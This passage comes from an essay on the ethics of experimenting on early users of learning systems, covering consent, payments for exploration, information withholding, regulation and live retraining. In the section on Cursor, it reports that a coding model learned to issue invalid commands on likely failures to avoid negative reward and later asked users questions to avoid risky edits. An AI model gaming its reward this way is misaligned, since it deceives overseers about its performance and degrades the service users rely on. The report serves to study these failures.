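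A designer can sometimes collect applications first and then draw lots to decide who goes early. But a lottery is a poor justification for severe harm. Suppose fifty of 1,000 patients have to try a drug that kills one in fifty. Before the draw, everyone faces a risk of one in 1,000, which many people would accept for a large enough benefit. After the draw, fifty people face a risk of one in fifty, and the others face none. The fifty would have little to complain about if all 1,000 had agreed to the draw. But if nobody asked them, the doctor can't justify the risk by pointing out that it might have fallen on someone else. Nash regret can similarly miss unequal outcomes, since it measures each user's prospects before the system draws an option.

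### A duty to take part

Perhaps early users owe it to others to take part. In 2005 the philosopher John Harris argued that people have an obligation to take part in medical research, partly because free riding is unfair. Anyone who wants to benefit from medical advances, he argued, should be prepared to join the research that makes them possible. Nearly every patient uses treatments that doctors first tested on somebody else. By the same reasoning, an early user would be accepting worse service in return for benefits already received.

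The argument works best when the burden is small and everyone shares in the benefits. Few people could reasonably refuse to let a hospital learn from their records while they rely on what it learned from other people's. The argument is weaker when someone is asked to take a treatment that looks worse. Critics have objected that a general duty to help others doesn't require a particular patient to join a particular trial, because people can choose how to help, for example by giving money or blood.

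People also owe different amounts. Those whom researchers have long left out of trials have benefited less from past research, so by Harris's reasoning they owe less. The first users of a new learning system have no earlier users to repay. They may have benefited from other research, but it isn't obvious why they should repay that debt to a private company that keeps the improved policy for itself.

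Even if users did have such a duty, a designer wouldn't be entitled to enforce it. The philosopher Don Marquis suggested that only an ethics of conscription could justify the way doctors run trials. Freedman answered that conscription might let the practice continue but would "scarcely justify it". Enrolling users in an experiment without telling them is close to conscription, though the stakes are usually much lower.

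### Where the answers agree and where they differ

All these positions allow learning when early users can expect to do at least as well as they would have without it. The trial of the 50% and 70% lessons meets this condition if the school's old lesson passed only 40% of students. More students pass overall, no one is made worse off for the sake of others, and the only complaint left is that later students gain even more. The same was probably true of Amazon's early students.

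However, the comparison must be with the best proven option. If a neighbouring school already had a lesson with a 65% pass rate and was willing to share it, the 40% lesson would be a poor justification for the trial.

The positions also agree that nobody should bear a risk that teaches the system nothing useful. In the trial with 80 students per lesson, students 101 to 160 helped answer a question that was already mostly settled. A utilitarian objects that fewer of them passed than could have, and a Kantian objects even more strongly, because the trial used those students as a means to learn almost nothing.

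The moral views begin to differ when the early students lose a little. If B is equally likely to be good or bad, the first hundred students can expect 2.5 fewer passes in total, and the other 900 can expect 45 more. A utilitarian would run the trial. Someone who accepts clinical equipoise would too, if teachers honestly disagreed about B. A strict Kantian would first want the students who might get B to agree. If students arrive in close to random order and can retake the test, the case for the trial seems strong, and asking for their agreement would burden the school very little.

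The sharpest disagreement is over severe harm with a small chance of a large benefit. Suppose each pass is a life saved, the horizon is 10,000 patients, and treatment B has a 2% chance of being the better one. Giving B to fifty of the first hundred patients would save about 20 lives on average and cause about 10 deaths, so a utilitarian who only counts lives would do it. But there is a 98% chance that the trial would kill ten people and save no one. No responsible doctor would recommend B to a patient, so there is no equipoise, and each of the fifty would be taking a large risk, almost certainly for nothing, for the sake of strangers. Raising the horizon to a million patients would multiply the expected number of lives saved by a hundred, but it would give the fifty no better reason to accept B.

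## Consent, compensation and oversight for early users

If it is acceptable to give early users worse service at times for the sake of later ones, the designer has to decide what to tell them, what to offer in return and who should check the arrangement. Bird, Barocas and colleagues raised such questions in *Exploring or Exploiting?* (2016) about "autonomous experimentation", in which a program runs experiments on users by itself. In an ordinary product test, an employee picks two versions, decides how many users see each and reads the results. In Amazon's linear algebra course, by contrast, the learning system chose the order of activities, and nobody approved a particular order before a student got it.

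Bird and colleagues thought these risks had received too little attention, especially in services that large populations depend on, such as transport and health care. They used three principles: protecting users' autonomy, minimizing their risk and distributing the risk fairly. A consent form can help protect autonomy, but it does little to show whether the risk is distributed fairly, because a user who agrees to a risk can't see how much risk everyone else is taking.

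### Consent when the risk keeps changing

In a conventional trial, a patient can read on the consent form what the treatments are and the chance of getting each one. In the trial of the 50% and 70% lessons, student 1 has an even chance of getting the weaker lesson and student 900 has about a 2% chance, so the same form can't be accurate for both. The school could update the form with the system's current odds, but this wouldn't work for Cursor's coding assistant because few users would read a new form every five hours.

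The designer may also be unable to list the options. In *Taking the Person Seriously*, a paper on personalized online services, Greene, Shmueli and Ray (2023) point out that random exploration can have unforeseen consequences for "unlucky" people and groups. But users can still agree to limits that the designer lists. Under the stage-wise floor, for example, the school could promise that no student's expected pass rate would fall below 54%, compared with the usual 60%. It would have to ask for consent again before it loosened the limit or added a new kind of activity, and the system couldn't try the new activity on anyone who hadn't answered.

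Refusing can also have worse consequences than it does in a clinical trial. A patient who declines to join normally gets the usual treatment, while someone who rejects an app's terms may lose access to it. Issues in Science and Technology's *AI Lacks Ethic Checks for Human Experimentation* mentions experiments with biometric and payment systems in refugee camps, where people may have no realistic alternative. A designer can make refusal easier by keeping the baseline available. If 30% of students chose the old lesson, about 143 would have to be offered the new one to enroll 100, and those who enrolled might differ from the rest.

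### Paying people to go first

Peter Frazier, David Kempe, Jon Kleinberg and Robert Kleinberg studied what happens when users choose for themselves and a planner pays them to explore. *Incentivizing Exploration with Heterogeneous Value of Money* (Han, Kempe and Qiang, 2015) explains the model with an online shop that sells cameras. Each customer wants the camera that looks best in the current reviews, but the shop also wants reviews of little-known cameras. The shop can discount those cameras enough to make up the difference.

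If lesson B is equally likely to be good or bad, taking it lowers a student's expected pass rate by five percentage points. If a pass is worth $1,000 to the student, a $50 payment makes up for that. If the first student to take B fails, B's expected pass rate falls to 50%, and the next student would need a $100 payment. Paying fifty students $50 each in advance would cost $2,500, while the 900 later students would gain 45 expected passes, worth $45,000.

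Kempe (2015), in *Incentivizing Exploration*, gives the exact relation between payments and results. If the planner can spend a share $b$ of the best achievable total reward, it can guarantee a share $\rho$ of that reward if and only if

$$\sqrt{b}+\sqrt{1-\rho}\ \ge\ \sqrt{\gamma}$$

where $\gamma$ is how much each reward counts compared with the one before. With $\gamma$ at 0.9, a planner who pays nothing can guarantee only 10% of the best total. Spending 10% raises the guarantee to 60%, and spending 25% raises it to 80%. These are worst-case figures, and many real problems need less. Chen, Frazier and Kempe (2018), in *Incentivizing Exploration by Heterogeneous Users*, show that differences in taste can provide "free exploration", much as varied users help the greedy algorithm.

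Paying early users can create a new unfairness. Han and colleagues point out that richer people may care less about extra money, and that a professional photographer may be less willing than an amateur to accept a worse camera for a discount. The same offer is therefore likely to attract the people who need the money most, who will then do more of the exploring.

A payment in advance also covers only the expected loss. A student who takes B and then fails the test has $50 but still hasn't passed. That may be acceptable if the student can retake the test. If the risk is serious injury, the designer should also promise to compensate anyone who is harmed.

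### Steering people by what they are not told

A planner who cannot pay users can sometimes get them to explore by withholding information. Kremer, Mansour and Perry (2014), in *Implementing the “Wisdom of the Crowd”*, give the example of the navigation app Waze, whose president acknowledged that it sometimes recommends a road because it has no information about it. The driver's trip then provides information that helps later drivers.

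In a road version of their worked example, road 1 saves anywhere from −1 to 5 minutes and road 2 anywhere from −5 to 5, with every value in each range equally likely. Each road's saving is fixed, so one trip reveals it. The first driver takes road 1, which saves 2 minutes on average, compared with zero for road 2.

If the app publishes the result, the second driver tries road 2 only if road 1 made the first driver's trip longer, which has a one-in-six chance. Otherwise nobody ever tries road 2. There is about a one-in-five chance that all the drivers then miss a faster road.

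Suppose the app keeps the result secret and recommends road 2 to the second driver whenever road 1 saved less than a minute. The driver can infer from this recommendation only that road 1 saves between −1 and 1 minutes. Road 1's average saving over that range is zero, the same as road 2's, so the driver has no reason to refuse. The chance that road 2 gets tested doubles to one in three.

The third driver may get the same recommendation for two reasons. Either the second driver found road 2 faster, or nobody has tried it and road 1 saved only a little over a minute. The driver can't tell which, and the possible benefit of the first makes up for the risk of the second. By the paper's general formula, the app can use the third driver for a test if road 1 saved up to about 2.5 minutes, and by the sixth driver it can test road 2 whatever road 1 saved. (The paper's own calculation gives 3.23 minutes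 and the fourth driver, but it overlooks that road 2 turns out slower in half of the second driver's tests.)

Kremer and colleagues assume that drivers know the app's rule, so a driver could agree to the rule in advance. But if road 1 saved 0.9 minutes, the second driver would refuse road 2 on learning this, so the recommendation works only because the app withholds that fact. A general notice seems enough when the loss is a few minutes and the driver can ignore the advice, but it isn't enough for a drug. *Incentivized Exploration with Stochastic Covariates* (2024) notes that medical trials must disclose information to meet standards of informed consent. Patients in a trial often can't see which treatment they got, as *Exploration and Incentivizing Participation in Randomized Trials* (2022) points out, whereas users of a recommender can see what it chose. Patients therefore depend more on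 what the doctors disclose at the start.

A planner can pay users to explore instead of keeping earlier results secret from them. Kremer and colleagues conclude that a planner with money should spend it all on the second user. In the road example, a payment worth 2 minutes would persuade the second driver to test road 2 without knowing road 1's result. If the app told the driver everything, it would have to pay whatever road 1 had saved, which averages about 2.1 minutes, so disclosure would raise the payment by only about 4%. The app would have to pay more drivers if results varied from trip to trip, but in this example it has little excuse for secrecy.

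Secrecy can also fail when users might learn earlier results on their own. In *On Incentivized Exploration beyond Bayesianism and Full-Information*, Chakarov, Cohen and Srebro (2026) give an example in which each user has a 50% chance of privately learning all the earlier results, and the planner can't tell who has. If the first option turns out well, no recommendation to try the second will persuade everyone, so a planner restricted to recommendations that everyone will follow never tests it. Chakarov and colleagues prove that more general messages can still work in this example, but not in every case.

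Even when users have no other information, persuading them to follow recommendations slows learning. According to *Incentivizing Exploration with Linear Contexts and Combinatorial Actions*, earlier methods multiplied regret by exponentially large factors. Thompson sampling avoids much of this slowdown because users will willingly follow its recommendations once the system has a modest number of results for each option.

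### What research rules and the law cover

*The Ethics of Online Controlled Experiments (A/B Testing)* (Polonioli, Ghioni and colleagues, 2023) contrasts research institutions, where ethics boards review experiments on people, with companies, whose product tests rarely get an ethics review. In the United States, the Common Rule covers research on people that federal agencies conduct or fund, and defines research as a systematic investigation designed to contribute to generalizable knowledge. A university with a federal grant to compare two lessons would therefore come under the rule, while a company that ran the same comparison to improve its own course generally wouldn't, although the students would face the same risk. Trials of new drugs need review whoever pays for them.

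Polonioli and colleagues also report James Grimmelmann's concern about "IRB laundering", in which academics avoid their institutional review boards by working with a company. Benbunan-Fich suggested asking users for explicit consent, much as websites ask about cookies, and setting up an independent board to hear complaints.

Requiring consent only for tests could backfire. In a post for Harvard's Petrie-Flom Center (2015), Michelle Meyer argues that it can be more ethical to test two versions without consent than to impose one on everyone based on intuition. Meyer calls the opposite reaction the "A/B illusion". For example, a school could replace lesson A with lesson B for everyone without asking, even though a trial on fifty students would put far fewer students at risk of failing. This is a good argument against untested launches, but it is much weaker when the baseline already has years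 of good results, because keeping A is then a safe choice.

European data protection law applies to companies too, but it doesn't always require consent. Greene and colleagues explain that under the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), a company may be able to rely on "contractual necessity" or "legitimate interest". The company may have to assess the effects of risky data processing, but it doesn't have to publish the assessment. The law also gives people a right to human intervention in some automated decisions. Greene and colleagues doubt that such intervention can work while a system is learning online, since a person may be able to review a decision only after it has done harm.

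The EU's AI Act of 2024 deals with live tests more directly. It classes systems that evaluate learning outcomes in education as high-risk, including those that use the results to steer a student's learning. A company that tests such a system on real people before release generally needs their informed consent and must be able to reverse the system's decisions. Once the product is on the market, the consent rule for tests no longer applies, even if the system is still learning. Other duties then apply, such as managing risks and limiting feedback loops. The Act takes effect in stages, and in 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying the rules for high-risk systems.

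A company outside medicine that improves a low-risk product by experimenting on its own users can often do so without an ethics review or specific consent. In the United States, which has no general law like the GDPR, it may be bound by little more than consumer protection law and its own terms of service.

### Pupils and bystanders

Pupils usually can't refuse the software, because the school chooses it and attendance is compulsory. Parents can consent for them, but a parent who objects may have no other class to choose. The Common Rule exempts much research on normal teaching methods if it is unlikely to harm pupils' opportunity to learn the required material. A school that expects the first pupils to learn less shouldn't rely on that exemption.

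For a single exercise, notice to parents and an easy way to return to the usual lesson may be enough. A year-long course needs stricter limits on each step, since a pupil can't easily repeat a wasted year. Those limits slow the system's learning most when the existing course is poor. A school can recover some speed by combining results from several classes, but it should avoid starting with the pupils whose parents are least likely to complain.

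Consent is even less useful for bystanders. A pedestrian never sees a self-driving car's terms of service, and nobody can pay the victims of its mistakes in advance because nobody knows who they will be. The designer has to rely on hard constraints, permission from a public authority and compensation after an accident. The constraints may permanently prevent the car from learning some useful manoeuvres, but its owner has no right to endanger strangers so that it learns faster.

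### Companies that retrain on live reactions

Cursor has published unusually detailed accounts of retraining its coding model on live users. *Improving Composer through real-time RL* (Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, March 2026) describes how the company turns users' reactions into rewards and uses them to update the model. Cursor tests each new version before release and holds it back if performance falls significantly. In a comparison on live users, the retrained model's edits stayed in the code 2.28% more often, and users sent 3.13% fewer dissatisfied follow-up messages.

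The model still learned two bad habits. Cursor originally discarded examples in which the model issued an invalid command, such as a faulty request to read a file. The model learned to issue invalid commands on tasks it was likely to fail, because doing so avoided a negative reward. Cursor fixed this by counting those commands as failures. Later, the model asked users more and more questions instead of making risky edits, because it wasn't penalized for code it didn't write. Staff monitoring the model saw the number of edits fall and changed the reward.

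Jackson and colleagues argue that live users make cheating harder to hide than a simulation does, and that each attempt serves as a bug report. That is true, but the users who receive the broken commands become testers. They don't report in the post how many people this affected or for how long.

*Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*, by Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain, describes training the model behind Cursor's code suggestions, which handles over 400 million requests a day. In a simplified version of the reward, the model gets 0.75 for an accepted suggestion, −0.25 for a rejected one and zero for showing nothing, so a suggestion raises its average reward only if the user has more than a 25% chance of accepting it. The retrained model made 21% fewer suggestions, and users accepted them at a 28% higher rate. The post doesn't say what users were told about the training or whether they could decline,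 although the company's terms may cover this.

Recommender systems use similar methods. *AIGQ* (2026) reports that on Taobao, a Chinese shopping site, daily updates based on clicks increased the share of search suggestions that people clicked. *OneRec-V2 Technical Report* (2025) describes how engineers at the video company Kuaishou replaced a model of users' preferences with users' actual reactions. The earlier method could collect fresh results from only 1% of users. In live tests, training on reactions increased watch time by 0.61%, compared with 0.54% for the older method. It isn't clear that this benefits users, who may not want to watch more videos. If the system is learning mainly to keep people watching, a company can hardly tell early users that a better service will compensate them.

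Asking for volunteers would be a fairer way to begin. RLinf's *A First Look at the “Last Mile” of Agent Deployment*, a guide to software for this kind of training, suggests first trying it on users who opt in to experiments with new models. Relying on volunteers slows the first updates and may teach the system more about enthusiasts than about ordinary users.

### Four duties and what they cost

The first duty is to tell users roughly where they are in the order of arrival. Telling them slows learning if they can refuse a recommendation. In the road example, if drivers know their exact place, the app can persuade the second driver to test road 2 in one case in three. If there are many drivers and they don't know their place, it can persuade the second driver in every case. Kremer and colleagues show that vaguer information about place allows more exploration. A school could therefore tell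 students only that they are among the first hundred, which is most of what they need to know to judge their risk. Some students will then wait, which slows learning further.

A designer should also decide in advance when to stop. In the original two-lesson trial, suppose the school drops lesson B if fewer than five of the first ten students who take it pass. If B's true pass rate is 40%, the school drops it 63% of the time, which spares forty students from taking it. If the rate is 70%, the school has a 4.7% chance of dropping B by mistake, which loses 94 passes. If the two rates are equally likely, the rule saves about 2.5 passes on average and loses about 2.2. With 10,000 students, the expected loss rises to about 24 passes, so the school would want more evidence before dropping B. The rule also requires someone to watch the results and a safe fallback, both of which Oralytics had.

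Reporting results by cohort, such as the first hundred students and the next hundred, would reveal losses that an overall average hides. This barely slows learning if the school only has to sort existing records, but a useful comparison also needs students who get the old lesson at the same time. If lesson B is good, keeping a tenth of students on lesson A means one fewer expected pass per hundred students. With 100 students in each group, the difference in pass rates has a standard error of about seven percentage points, so a real loss of ten points could easily look like chance. The school should wait until each cohort finishes before publishing its figures, because students who can choose might otherwise all pick the same lesson on the basis of a few lucky early results.

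Finally, early users should get the improved service later. If B turns out to be the 40% lesson, thirty of the fifty students who took it are expected to fail. If those thirty retake the course with lesson A and 60% pass, the total rises to 38, compared with the 30 who would have passed if all fifty had taken A once. The true figure may be lower, since students who fail once may be weaker than average. Offering retakes doesn't slow learning if the school keeps the first results, unless students try less hard because they expect a second chance. Retaking the course takes students' time, though, and the school has to find thirty extra places.
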